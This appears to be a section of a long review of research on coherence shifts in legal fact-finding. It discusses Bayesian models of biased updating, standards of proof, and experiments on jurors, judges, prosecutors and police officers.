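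Suppose that jurors know about coherence shifts. Once they lean towards guilt, they can predict that the remaining evidence will on balance seem more incriminating than it otherwise would, and that their belief in guilt will therefore grow. Standard Bayesian reasoners who could foresee this would have to raise their estimate at once or prevent the shift. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian models therefore can't make predictable polarization rational, whatever background beliefs they assume. This argument applies to Jern and colleagues' models.

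Dorst thinks that predictable polarization can be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious. The coherence experiments use ambiguous evidence on purpose, so this defence might apply to them. Someone would still have to show that the participants responded to the ambiguity in one of the ways Dorst's proof allows.

### Misread signals and stored interpretations

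Economists have modelled what happens when people misinterpret evidence without knowing it. In *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999), a person receives a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true, and each signal is more likely than not to point to the true one. The first signal makes the person lean towards one hypothesis. From then on, they have a fixed probability of misreading any signal that contradicts their leaning as supporting it. They apply Bayes' theorem correctly to the signals as they perceive them.

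Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time and a person misreads half of the signals that contradict their current view. They perceive three signals in a row for hypothesis A. They take each to have a likelihood ratio of .6/.4 = 1.5, so they reach odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a 77% probability. The first signal does have that ratio. But they would perceive each later signal as favouring A with probability .8 if A is true and .7 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is only 8/7. The correct odds are about 2 to 1, or 66%.

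If the next two signals seem to favour B, the person still thinks A is 60% likely. But they never misread a signal as contradicting their leaning, so both signals should get full weight. The correct probability of A is then 47%, which means the person favours A when B is more likely.

More information doesn't necessarily help. If the first signal is misleading, 60 of the next 100 will typically point to the truth, but the person will misread about 30 of them. Together with the 40 that point to the false hypothesis, that makes about 70 signals the person counts in its favor. Rabin and Schrag show that someone can become almost certain of a false hypothesis this way.

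In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) suggest that people remember their interpretation of ambiguous evidence and forget that it was ambiguous. In their model, signal *a* favours state A, signal *b* favours state B, and signal *ab* is open to interpretation. A person who receives *ab* interprets it as favouring whichever state they already think more likely, stores only that interpretation, and updates on it as if the signal had been clear.

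In their example, clear signals are right two thirds of the time, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. The next table shows three people's confidence in A. The first starts at 75% and the second at 25%. The third also starts at 25% but ignores ambiguous signals, as a Bayesian with a perfect memory would.

| Signal | Starts at 75%, stores interpretations | Starts at 25%, stores interpretations | Starts at 25%, ignores ambiguous signals |
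|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 86% | 40% | 40% |
| *ab* | 92% | 25% | 40% |
| none | 92% | 25% | 40% |
| *ab* | 96% | 14% | 40% |
| *b* | 92% | 8% | 25% |
| *a* | 96% | 14% | 40% |
| *ab* | 98% | 8% | 40% |
| *a* | 99% | 14% | 57% |

The clear signals favour A by three to one, yet the person in the third column has become more confident in B. When signals are this accurate, two such people can polarize permanently if more than a quarter of the signals are ambiguous.

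Fryer and colleagues call this "double updating", and it is the same error as the juror's 58 to 1. The person uses their prior belief twice, first to interpret the signal and again when combining the prior with that interpretation. Someone who has to act immediately can do no better than to interpret each ambiguous signal in line with what they believe, but it is a mistake to then treat that interpretation as new evidence.

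Fryer and colleagues tested their model on 608 people online, who gave their opinions on climate change and the death penalty before and after reading six research summaries on each. People interpreted the summaries in line with their prior opinions, which is compatible with ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Because the summaries were close to neutral on average, the test of double updating was whether people's final opinions became more extreme. This happened for 23% of participants on climate change and 31% on the death penalty. The paper's headline figure of over half instead counts anyone who moved away from the average final opinion on at least one topic.

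This is modest support. If people's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, some will become more extreme by chance, and no control group answered twice without reading the summaries. The overall spread of opinion increased significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty.

Both models also predict that early evidence has lasting influence, because it determines how people interpret what comes later. This prediction fits the experiments on shoppers better than those on mock jurors, who mostly gave more weight to the evidence they received last.

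### Coherence networks and Bayesian networks

In the stored-interpretation model, the error occurs in memory. A similar error can occur in a constraint network because its links run both ways. A witness node activates the verdict, and that activation returns to the witness node and then strengthens the verdict again. Influence also travels both ways in the probabilistic networks that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, so a belief in guilt can change the estimate of a witness's reliability. But in Pearl's method for simple networks without loops, the message a node sends to a neighbour leaves out whatever came from that neighbour, which prevents double counting.

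Thagard compared ECHO with Pearl's networks in the paper on explanatory coherence mentioned earlier. He found that ECHO can be given a probabilistic interpretation, but replacing it with a probabilistic network is difficult in practice, partly because of the number of probabilities required. If a piece of evidence depends on five yes-or-no facts, a full probabilistic network needs its probability under all 32 combinations, and few jurors could supply them. ECHO needs only a rough idea of which claims support or contradict one another. This makes it more plausible as a psychological model, but it doesn't show that ECHO's conclusions are as strong as the evidence warrants.

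In 2004, Simon, Snow and Read suggested that Bayesian models can't capture bidirectional reasoning. Jern and colleagues disagree, and point to the Boltzmann machine, a type of constraint network that carries out probabilistic inference. Simon and Read now also consider Bayesian and coherence-based models compatible. They argue that the brain can only approximate Bayesian reasoning because it has limited time and resources, and that some models of how to use limited resources well closely resemble coherence-based reasoning. In their view, Bayesian models describe the calculation a reasoner performs, while coherence networks describe the hardware that performs it, which may introduce its own errors.

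Simon and Read are probably right that both kinds of theory can be useful. But even if the theories are compatible in this sense, a particular juror's shift could be a good or bad approximation, depending on the numbers.

### What experiments would have to measure

The ratings in the libel experiments can't provide those numbers. They measure beliefs about the case, such as whether Smith's message was well founded, and those should change as people learn more about it. But the probability of a piece of evidence if the defendant were guilty, and its probability if not, should stay fixed unless the person learns something new that bears on them.

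Researchers would therefore need to ask people, before they lean toward a verdict, how likely guilt is, how reliable each witness is, how probable each statement would be under either verdict, and which pieces of evidence depend on one another. From these answers, researchers could calculate what each person should believe at the end. A juror whose estimate of the eyewitness's reliability rises from .6 to .73, and whose odds of guilt rise from 9:1 to 36:1, has reasoned correctly. If the odds rise to 58:1, the juror has counted some evidence twice. To allow for conservatism, researchers could have the same people judge similar evidence in a case where they have no leaning.

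None of the experiments described so far measured all of this. Qiao and Lagnado came closest by asking people how likely each item of evidence would be if the suspect were guilty and if the suspect were innocent, but they were studying order effects and did not test for double counting.

Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can strictly rule out Bayesian reasoning, because participants might have unmeasured beliefs that would justify any response. Random assignment makes this explanation much less plausible. If researchers show everyone the same facts and vary only their order or the side each participant argues for, the groups should start with similar beliefs, and any lasting difference needs another explanation. The order could itself be informative if participants think, for example, that lawyers put their best evidence first. This is hard to believe of Miller and colleagues'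 gambles, where students knew the exact odds and prizes. The first fact still had a large effect on their choices, which is a clear error, though it is uncertain how much of it came from revaluing the later facts.

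## Confidence and the standard of proof

A juror who has counted some evidence twice will be surer of the verdict than the evidence warrants. This can decide the outcome in court, because the standard of proof depends on how sure fact-finders are. In *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction*, Engel (2008) quotes the commentary on Pennsylvania's jury instructions, which describes proof beyond reasonable doubt as bringing jurors to "a particular state of certainty". German law relies even more on the judge's state of mind. It requires the judge to be personally convinced in civil as well as criminal cases, and the German Supreme Court has ruled that even a very high probability is not enough if the judge still has doubts to overcome.

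A coherence shift can overcome those doubts without the judge learning anything new. *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* recounts a related complaint by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argues that reasonable doubt isn't a genuine standard of proof because it depends on how confident the juror feels rather than on how well the evidence supports guilt.

### How a shift could raise confidence

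A juror who believes both the eyewitness and the friend who gives the defendant an alibi has a reason to hesitate before either verdict, but loses that reason after deciding that the friend was lying. Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, likewise trace overconfidence mainly to people devaluing evidence that conflicts with their conclusion.

The network models make the same prediction. In the parallel constraint satisfaction model, a wide gap between the verdicts represents high confidence, and a slight difference in the evidence can produce one. Since the network can settle almost as coherently on the wrong verdict, confidence that comes from coherence is a poor guide to who is right. Students in the libel case also grew more confident between their preliminary leaning and their verdict without any significant change in their ratings, so something besides the shift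 must affect confidence too.

If shifts raise confidence, people whose ratings shift more should feel surer. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, tested this with snacks. People recruited online rated 100 snacks on how much they would like each as a daily snack, from 1 to 100, and on how pleasurable and how nutritious it was. They then chose between 50 pairs of snacks, said how sure they were of each choice, and rated all the snacks again. Among the 50 people in the analysis, the typical choice widened the gap between the two snacks by about 2.8 points in favour of the chosen one.

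Larger shifts went with higher confidence. When Lee and Holyoak predicted confidence from both the initial gap between the snacks and the shift, the standardised weights were .40 for the gap and .17 for the shift. At the same initial gap, a shift one standard deviation larger went with confidence about a sixth of a standard deviation higher. Close choices produced larger shifts than easy ones, but people still felt less sure of them, so the larger shifts didn't fully make up for the difficulty.

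In that experiment, people gave their second ratings after stating their confidence, so feeling sure may have led them to rate the snacks further apart. Four more experiments addressed this by adding a round of ratings before participants knew they would have to choose. Participants first did another task with the snacks, such as judging how similar two of them were or deciding what time of day they would eat one. On average, their ratings had already shifted in favour of the snacks they would later choose, and larger shifts went with higher confidence in the choice.

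Part of this result could still come from careless first ratings, which is the objection Chen and Risen raised to the research on consumer choice. Someone whose first ratings understate a strong preference will probably correct them later and will also choose with confidence, even though the preference hasn't changed. Lee and Holyoak answer that later ratings predicted confidence better than earlier ones, which shouldn't happen if every round were an equally noisy measure of a fixed preference. They think considering the snacks refines people's sense of what they like.

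If so, the added confidence is at least partly deserved, because the person has learned something about their own taste. But a juror can't learn where the defendant was by consulting their impression of the alibi. The snack experiments therefore support the link between shifts and confidence, but they can't show whether a juror's confidence is excessive.

### When confident people disagree

The students in the libel case read the same arguments and split almost evenly, but they were mostly confident of their verdicts. If people split evenly over a factual question, at most half of them can be right, however sure they feel.

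The same reasoning works for uneven splits. Let *c* be the average probability people give to their own answer being right, and *m* the share of people in the larger camp. Then

average overconfidence ≥ *c* − *m*

In the study of Jenny and Mark by Read and colleagues, 37% bought the engagement necklace and 63% didn't. People were still quite confident, and hardly anyone chose the middle of the confidence scale. Suppose they had all been 90% sure whether the couple would stay together. At most 63% of them could have been right, so their confidence would have been at least 27 points too high on average.

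The 90% is invented, however, because the participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. A rating of 4 out of 5 might mean "I think there is an 80% chance that I'm right" or just "I've made up my mind". We can't calculate *c* without knowing which.

Another problem with the libel case is that some of its disputes concerned law and policy. Whether the law should regulate the internet isn't a factual question, so two students could confidently disagree about it without either having made a factual mistake.

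A juror can acquit while thinking that the defendant probably did it, because an acquittal means only that the prosecution hasn't proved guilt. Two jurors could therefore agree about the facts and still reach different verdicts, so estimates of the chance of guilt are more informative than verdicts. In the theft case that Glöckner and Engel used, those estimates averaged roughly 80% among people who convicted and 40% among people who acquitted. The people who acquitted were far from certain that the suspect was innocent, but the two groups still differed by about 40 points after reading the same case.

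Researchers also choose these cases because they divide people. Someone who is right in 80% of all the cases in which they feel 80% sure will look badly overconfident if tested only on cases that divide people evenly. Researchers would need many cases with known answers, including easy ones, to find out whether coherence shifts make people overconfident in general.

### Carrying a middling case past reasonable doubt

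Simon argued in 2004 that coherence shifts lead to systematic legal errors, because fact-finders end up with "inflated support for the chosen decision". If the standard of proof is a degree of belief, a shift could raise a fact-finder's belief above that standard even when the evidence is weak or ambiguous.

To put numbers on this, we need a figure for reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to give one. According to Dhami, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, theorists often put it at about .90, following the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. One way to get from the ratio to the probability is to choose the threshold that minimises the expected harm from wrong verdicts:

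threshold = harm of convicting an innocent person / (harm of convicting an innocent person + harm of acquitting a guilty one)

If the first harm is ten times the second, the threshold is 10/11, or about .91.

An invented case has five independent items of evidence, three incriminating and two exonerating, and the juror starts at even odds of guilt. The first column of numbers gives the correct likelihood ratio for each item, and the other two give the ratios that jurors with different leanings might come to assign.

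| | Deserved | Juror leaning towards guilt | Juror leaning towards innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three incriminating items | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Each of two exonerating items | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Odds of guilt | 3 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Probability of guilt | 75% | 94% | 33% |

The evidence supports a 75% probability of guilt, which would win a civil suit but should lead to an acquittal in a criminal trial. The juror leaning towards guilt hasn't changed any single ratio very much, but the changes all go in the same direction and multiply together, which raises the probability above 90%. The juror leaning towards innocence has misread the evidence about as badly but still reaches the correct verdict.

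The example depends on the case being close enough to the threshold that modest changes matter. If the deserved odds were 1 to 20, the same changes would bring them to only about 1 to 4. The example also treats the juror's ratings as likelihood ratios, but none of the libel or theft experiments measured likelihood ratios.

Simon (2026) has since extended the criticism to judges, arguing in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* that the predominant strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. The essay attributes these violations to the cognitive processes that make complex decisions possible. It also considers what they imply for legal reasoning by AI, since machine learning builds on human performance and people judge its results against that performance.

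### Evidence the jury should not have heard

Jurors sometimes hear evidence that the judge should have kept out, such as a confession the police obtained unlawfully. An appeal court can let the conviction stand if the error was harmless, meaning it didn't affect the result. One way to decide is to set the improper evidence aside and ask whether the rest is enough to convict. As Glöckner and Engel explain, Simon objects that this test gives the improper evidence too little weight, because that evidence has probably also changed how the jurors saw the other evidence.

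Suppose the jurors in the invented case also heard a confession with a likelihood ratio of 5. The five lawful items justify odds of only 3 to 1. But the confession makes the jurors lean towards guilt, so they read the lawful items as the juror in the middle column does, at 16 to 1. If the appeal court excludes the confession but accepts the jurors' reading of the lawful items, it will find a 94% probability of guilt and uphold the conviction. The judges could instead form their own opinion from the transcript, but they would also know about the confession.

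In the theft case, adding DNA evidence changed how participants rated the eyewitness and the alibi, which gives the psychological premise some support. Even if some of that change was good reasoning, the added trust in the eyewitness should disappear if a court later finds that the laboratory mixed up the samples. An unlawfully obtained confession is different because it may well be true. A juror who trusts the eyewitness more after hearing it might have a more accurate view of the case. The objection to using the confession is then about the defendant's rights.

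It is harder to say what courts should do instead. They could ask whether the improper evidence contributed to the verdict, including by changing how jurors read the lawful evidence. But almost any evidence of guilt might have done that to some extent, so few errors would count as harmless and many more cases would need a retrial. Courts would need to know how often such evidence changes verdicts, and they can't work that out from an average shift of about one step on an eleven-point rating scale.

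### Experiments that change the standard

If jurors could distort the evidence enough to meet any standard of proof, a stricter standard would not change how often they convict. Some earlier experiments had found that several wordings of the instruction on the standard of proof did not affect conviction rates. Glöckner and Engel saw this as initial evidence that people might meet a stricter standard by distorting the evidence more.

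The second study of *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* varied the standard of proof in a complex legal case. The standard changed how participants divided between the verdicts, but the pattern of coherence shifts stayed the same. Participants therefore didn't seem to compensate for a stricter standard with larger shifts, and the stricter standard didn't make their reading of the evidence less one-sided.

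Glöckner and Engel tested the compensation idea with American model jury instructions for the two main standards, preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The instructions changed conviction rates in the intended direction, and coherence shifts did not undermine the effect. However, when participants were asked for the minimum probability of guilt needed to convict, their answers did not differ enough between the two standards.

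An earlier version of the work, *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (Engel and Glöckner, 2008), also reports fewer convictions under both standards than the evidence should have produced. The shifts did not make the jurors, as a group, too ready to convict. The size of the shifts in these experiments varied with both the verdict and the probabilities in the case, so shifts aren't always as constant as *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* suggests.

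Both sets of experiments are evidence against the idea that a strict standard is useless, but they don't refute Simon's main argument. Suppose a hundred jurors hear the invented case that deserves a 75% probability of guilt, and shifts spread their beliefs between 33% and 94%. Everyone above 50% would find for the claimant in a civil trial, while only those above 90% would convict in a criminal one. The stricter standard prevents many convictions, but every juror who still votes to convict is making a mistake, because the evidence supports only 75%. To detect such mistakes, researchers would have to know how strong the evidence was, as well as how many people convicted.

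How jurors understand the standard also seems to matter. *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* examines the practice of defining reasonable doubt for jurors and then telling them to search for the truth. Defendants have complained that the second instruction lowers the burden of proof to a preponderance of the evidence. Mock jurors who misunderstood the burden of proof convicted at 2.5 times the rate of those who understood it. But people who already want to convict may be more willing to believe that the law allows it.

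Glöckner and Engel's other main finding is more troubling. When they kept the facts of the case the same but massively changed the probabilities stated in it, neither the conviction rate nor the estimated probability of conviction changed. In the 2008 version, they slightly more cautiously report "very little effect" on conviction rates, and add that relying on intuition seems to reduce the influence of stated probabilities.

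One possible reason is that people can't tell whether a number is high or low without something to compare it with. Glöckner and Engel give the example of a juror who knows that eyewitnesses are often unreliable but doesn't distinguish between one who is 80% sure and one who is 99% sure. If the witnesses were actually right 80% and 99% of the time, whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, the likelihood ratios would be .80/.20 = 4 and .99/.01 = 99. If the odds of guilt were even beforehand, the first witness's testimony would raise the probability of guilt to 80% and the second's would raise it to 99%.

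Jurors have some excuse for ignoring how certain witnesses say they are, because a witness can be sure and wrong, but they have less excuse for ignoring a number from a laboratory that has measured its error rate. People don't ignore certainty altogether. Those who judged Simon, Stenstrom and Read's murder case convicted far more often when the eyewitness was "absolutely certain" than when the witness was "not certain at all". Perhaps a stark verbal contrast is easier to grasp than a percentage.

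Constraint satisfaction alone doesn't predict that people will neglect stated probabilities. In the weather-forecast model, a source that people trust more gets a stronger link, and a large enough change in the links changes the outcome. If jurors don't respond to stated probabilities, the more likely explanation is that the numbers never affected the strength of the links. Glöckner and Engel therefore recommend presenting probabilities in a form that judges and jurors can evaluate more easily.

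### The standard judges apply in civil cases

Fact-finders may also use a lower threshold than the law prescribes, so that a smaller shift is enough to cross it. Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, looked for this among Swiss judges and judicial clerks. In civil cases, Swiss law generally requires the court to have no serious doubt that the claim is true. Most legal scholars avoid putting a number on this, but those who do say it means a probability of more than 90%.

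Schweizer estimated the standard in three ways:

| Method | Result for the judges and clerks |
|---|---|
| Ask directly what degree of conviction a claimant needs | A high threshold, in line with legal doctrine |
| Ask how costly each kind of wrong decision would be, and calculate the threshold that minimises the cost | No different from preponderance of the evidence |
| Compare how convinced people were of a claim with whether they granted it | A 50% chance of granting the claim at a conviction of 63% |

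The second method uses the same formula as for reasonable doubt. If wrongly ordering a defendant to pay is as bad as wrongly rejecting a claim, the threshold is 1/2. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 2/3.

By the third method, the judges and clerks did not differ from a sample of the German public. The result is also close to the 70% that another study estimated for Israeli trial lawyers, whose law requires only a preponderance of the evidence. Thresholds also varied between people. Those with stronger loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, needed more conviction to grant a claim.

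Schweizer measured thresholds, not coherence shifts, but shifts could affect how to interpret the 63%. If a judge's belief moves towards the emerging decision before anyone asks about it, a judge who reports 63% might have reported 55% after reading the same evidence without a leaning. The evidence that wins a civil case could then be weaker than the figure implies. Judges who had decided to grant a claim may also have reported more conviction to match their decision.

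### A simulation of wrong verdicts

In a 2016 computer simulation for the Cultural Cognition Project, the law professor Dan Kahan tried to illustrate how many verdicts coherence shifts would get wrong. Each simulated case has four items of evidence for the prosecution, with likelihood ratios drawn at random between 1.05 and 20, and four for the defence, with the corresponding ratios below 1. An unbiased fact-finder multiplies the ratios. A biased one inflates each ratio in favour of the side that is ahead, and the inflation grows with the odds. When the odds reach 10 to 1, the inflation is a factor of two.

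In one example, the eight items of evidence should cancel out exactly, but the biased fact-finder becomes extremely confident in guilt or innocence depending on their order. Kahan then simulated 1,000 sets of 100 cases. Far fewer cases looked close to the biased fact-finder than to the unbiased one. With a threshold of .95 for conviction, the bias produced many more false convictions than false acquittals, where "false" means that the verdict differs from the one the unbiased fact-finder would reach.

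The imbalance arises because the two sides' evidence is equally strong on average, so a fact-finder who starts at even odds and multiplies the ratios correctly would convict in only about 7% of these cases. In nearly all the others, inflating the evidence of guilt may turn a correct acquittal into a conviction, while inflating the evidence of innocence doesn't change the verdict. Under the civil standard, the two kinds of error would be equally common.

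Kahan says that the numbers are "ginned up" for illustration and that nobody could choose realistic ones without a lot of guesswork. The formula also seems too strong. At odds of 10 to 1 in favour of guilt, defence evidence with a ratio of 1/2 would have no effect, and at higher odds it would count towards guilt. An early lead would then be very hard to overturn, whereas the mock jurors who judged Hans H. gave more weight to the evidence they heard last.

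The mix of cases matters just as much. Prosecutors usually drop their weakest cases, so a larger share of real defendants than simulated ones may face evidence that justifies a conviction. A shift towards innocence could then cause wrongful acquittals in many more trials than in the simulation.

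## Judges, lawyers and police officers as research subjects

Most participants in the legal experiments so far were students or internet volunteers. Police officers, lawyers and judges are trained to weigh evidence and see far more of it. Auditors and physicians distort new information despite their training, so legal professionals are probably not immune, though they might shift less.

In *It Must Have Been Him*, Carbone (2015) found no coherence shift in public defenders, the lawyers who represent defendants too poor to hire their own.

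### Nine public defenders

Nine lawyers aged 28 to 55 took part in an experiment by Carbone before a talk on biases in decision-making. They followed nearly the same procedure as 306 mock jurors in an earlier Carbone experiment. They first rated eight kinds of evidence in the abstract, from −7 (strongly implies innocence) to 7 (strongly implies guilt). Then they read about David Mitchell, who was accused of murdering a co-worker. They rated six items of evidence that pointed to either guilt or innocence, read two ambiguous ones (phone records and an alibi), gave their opinion on his guilt and rated everything again. Carbone randomly varied the order of the six items and which of them were incriminating.

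The table shows the average ratings of those six items. It leaves out 46 mock jurors whose verdict contradicted their earlier leaning.

| Participants | Before the case | During the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors who convicted | 0.47 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Mock jurors who acquitted | −0.76 | −1.51 | −1.46 |
| Public defenders | −1.83 | −1.63 | −2.10 |

Eight of the nine defenders thought Mitchell was not guilty. Carbone reversed the ratings of the ninth, so a more negative average means closer agreement with the defenders' own verdicts. Neither change in the defenders' averages was significant. Their ratings also did not become significantly more correlated with one another (alpha went from .38 to .47), whereas the mock jurors' alpha rose from .47 to .81. The defenders weren't very confident, averaging 49 on a scale from 0 to 100.

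The 216 ratings that Carbone cites came from only nine people, and one person's ratings are not independent of each other. With nine people, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the average shift is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual shifts. Among the mock jurors who acquitted, the first shift was only about 0.4 standard deviations, and an experiment with nine people would miss a shift of that size more than four times out of five.

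The defenders' ratings varied less than the mock jurors' did, so the result is a little more informative than this suggests. Working back from Carbone's test statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the first change runs from 1.0 point away from the defenders' verdict to 0.6 points towards it. That just excludes the 0.75-point shift of the mock jurors who acquitted. For the second change, the interval runs from 0.6 points away to 1.5 points towards, which leaves room for a large shift. (These intervals are only as good as the published statistics, which contain at least one mistake. The defenders' average for the ambiguous items is −2.28 at both the second and the third rating, yet the test of the difference between them gives a *t* of 1.60 and not zero.)

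The defenders were also unusually sympathetic to the defence. On a questionnaire about attitudes to criminal justice, where lower scores indicate more pro-defence views, they averaged 13 out of 85, while the mock jurors who acquitted averaged 33. They rated the evidence as more favourable to the defendant before reading the case than those jurors did after acquitting him. Carbone suggests that people who spend their careers questioning the prosecution's evidence may already have settled opinions of such evidence. If so, the result may not apply to judges, and the defenders' ratings could be steady without being accurate.

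### What the other experiments measured

To show a coherence shift, researchers need ratings of the same evidence before and after a person begins to favour a verdict. Most experiments on legal professionals have a different design. Some test whether an earlier decision or suspicion about a suspect affects how people judge later evidence. Others test whether judges are prone to general biases, such as influence from an irrelevant number. Finding either effect would make coherence shifts in professionals more plausible, but would not measure them.

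Of the experiments on judges, lawyers and police officers described here, only Carbone's measured the coherence shift itself, and it did not demonstrate one.

### Judging a suspect after ordering an arrest

A judge who has ordered a defendant's detention may later have to decide whether the same defendant is guilty. Three Swedish experiments by the same researchers tested whether such detention decisions affect how people handle the case afterwards. In each, participants either decided for themselves whether to hold a suspect or learned what someone else had decided.

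In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin had 60 police officers read 12 scenarios and prepare questions for the suspects. Engel (2022) reports in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, that officers tended to be biased against suspects they had arrested themselves.

Results for prosecutors were more mixed. In *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019) gave 40 prosecutors eight scenarios. The prosecutors rated the suspect's trustworthiness, new ambiguous evidence and the evidence as a whole, and decided whether to prosecute. They were able to argue against their own case before the decision and were reasonably balanced while making it, but they leaned more towards confirming guilt after pressing charges. By contrast, 60 law and psychology students leaned towards the guilt of arrested suspects at every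 stage.

This is some of the best evidence that legal training or experience helps. The timing is also the reverse of that in the libel case, where most of the shift came before the verdict. A bias that appears only after a decision is closer to what Festinger's dissonance theory predicts. But prosecutors press charges when they think the evidence is strong, so those who charged a suspect probably found the evidence more incriminating to begin with. Charging someone also changes the prosecutor's job, which is now to prove the case.

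In the third experiment, 64 judges each read eight scenarios, which were based on real criminal trials, according to Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science*. The judges were more likely to convict defendants who had been refused bail, and considered them less trustworthy. They rated the incriminating evidence and the total evidence as stronger, and convicted more often, when they had ordered the detention themselves than when a colleague had.

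This comparison may not show that ordering detention changed how the judges saw the evidence. Suppose ten judges read a file and five find it strong enough to detain the defendant. If the judges decide for themselves, only those five end up in the group that detained him. If they are instead told that a colleague detained him, all ten are in the comparison group, including the five who find the file weak. The first group will rate the evidence as stronger even if detaining him changes nobody's mind.

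Researchers could deal with this by asking judges to rate the evidence before and after the detention decision, which would also test directly for coherence shifts. Even without such a test, there is a reasonable case for giving the trial to a different judge, because a judge who found the file convincing enough to detain someone doesn't start the trial with an open mind, whether or not a coherence shift is the cause.

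### Police officers and new evidence

Police officers can't avoid forming suspicions, since an investigation needs a suspect. Florida International University's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) summarises an experiment by Steve Charman, a psychologist there, with 89 American officers, who averaged 20 years' experience, and a comparison group of 227 college students. Participants read a crime description containing incriminating, exonerating or neutral evidence about a suspect and estimated how likely the suspect was to be guilty. They then judged four more pieces of evidence: an alibi, an informant's testimony, a pair of handwriting samples, and the suspect's resemblance to a composite picture of the criminal.

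The more strongly officers believed in the suspect's guilt, the more they believed the informant, and the more alike they found the faces and the handwriting. The summary lists no such effect for the alibi. Charman calls the result a "bias snowball effect", because each item that seems incriminating strengthens the belief in guilt, which then affects how officers judge the next item.

It may be reasonable to believe the informant more, just as DNA evidence can justify more trust in an eyewitness. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the face and the handwriting. Knowing that someone is probably guilty may be a reason to expect their face to match the composite, but it doesn't make the two pictures look more alike.

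The reported link is between officers' own beliefs and their later ratings, so differences between officers could explain part of it. An officer who tends to think suspects are guilty may rate every item as incriminating. Charman varied the first evidence. If officers who first read incriminating evidence also gave the later items higher ratings than those who first read exonerating evidence, that could answer this objection, but the summary only includes findings about what officers believed.

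In a German experiment, 143 judges and prosecutors read a file that cast suspicion on the father of a badly injured victim. They were randomly assigned to read about a witness who either recognised a voice as the father's or said that it sounded much too young to be his. The descriptions of the witness and the scene were otherwise the same.

Participants rated the witnessing conditions as poorer when the testimony went against the suspicion, but their ratings of the witness's reliability and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The effect was small, and a joint test of all three ratings was not significant. The pattern is also odd, because the description fixed the witnessing conditions, yet that rating changed. A lower rating for reliability would be defensible, since people who suspect the father have some reason to think that a witness who clears him made a mistake.

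### Irrelevant details and general biases

Engel lists many biases that experimenters have found in judges. One is anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their own estimate towards it. Judges also show hindsight bias and give too little weight to how common something is in general. They have trouble ignoring evidence they have ruled inadmissible. They notice when the police have coerced a confession, but the confession still affects their decision.

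These results show that judges make some of the same mistakes as other people, but not that they reinterpret evidence to fit a verdict. For example, a prosecutor's sentencing demand can raise the sentence a judge imposes without changing the judge's opinion of any witness. Engel says that laypeople were the subjects of the research supporting the idea that people build a coherent story by reasoning in both directions.

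The survey also cites a 2015 study by Kahan and colleagues, in which laypeople's attitudes to prominent policy issues influenced their legal judgments but professional judges' attitudes did not. Legal training may therefore protect judges from some influences, such as their politics, but not from a leaning that comes from the case itself.

Rassin (2020), in *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, shows how much legally irrelevant details can affect verdicts. At a compulsory training conference, 105 Dutch criminal judges read a ten-page file about a man accused of beating up a stranger after an exchange of insults. In one version, the victim had mild, temporary memory loss, and the suspect had no psychiatric problems, a single childhood offence and a trustworthy-looking face. In the other, the victim had permanent injuries, and the suspect was a psychopath with a record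 of violence and an untrustworthy-looking face. The evidence of his guilt was the same in both versions. Of the judges who read the milder version, 32% convicted, compared with 62% of the others.

That is a very large difference for professionals. It isn't clear which detail caused it, because Rassin changed all of them together and also put the exonerating evidence later in the harsher version. A record of violence makes it somewhat more likely that a man committed another assault, even if judges are not supposed to use it that way. The judges didn't rate the separate items, so we can't tell whether they saw the evidence as stronger or just needed less of it to convict a man who seemed dangerous.

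The judges also chose from a list of 18 further investigations, half likely to incriminate the suspect and half likely to help him. Those who had convicted and those who had acquitted both chose an average of 2.3 incriminating investigations, but those who had convicted chose fewer that might help him (0.8 against 1.8). This is selective search after a decision, as in the experiment where shoppers began to favour supportive reviews only once they had chosen.

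De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025) used a version of the same assault case in *Justice at Risk?* but changed only one detail, telling some participants that an assessment had put the defendant at high or low risk of reoffending. Belgian and Dutch courts can see such assessments before they decide on guilt. The information changed neither the verdicts nor the ratings of the evidence among 368 students at a Belgian faculty of law and criminology, 236 students at a Dutch law school and 75 other Belgians eligible for jury service. Participants did find the defendant's denial more believable if the defendant was rated low-risk. The results may differ from those for the Dutch judges because of the number of details changed, the kind of details or the people tested, and De Beuf and colleagues call for a repeat with judges.

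Judges took part in the Polish experiment on the order of evidence, but they rated only the overall likelihood of guilt, so the experiment also does not show whether professionals re-evaluate the individual pieces of evidence.

### Experience and specialisation

Schmittat and Englich (2016), in *If You Judge, Investigate! Responsibility Reduces Confirmatory Information Processing in Legal Experts*, compared judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers working inside and outside their own specialism. All of them rated information more favourably if it supported their preliminary decision, but specialists, such as criminal lawyers deciding a criminal case, did so less than lawyers from other fields. In a pilot study, the lawyers from other fields did no better than laypeople.

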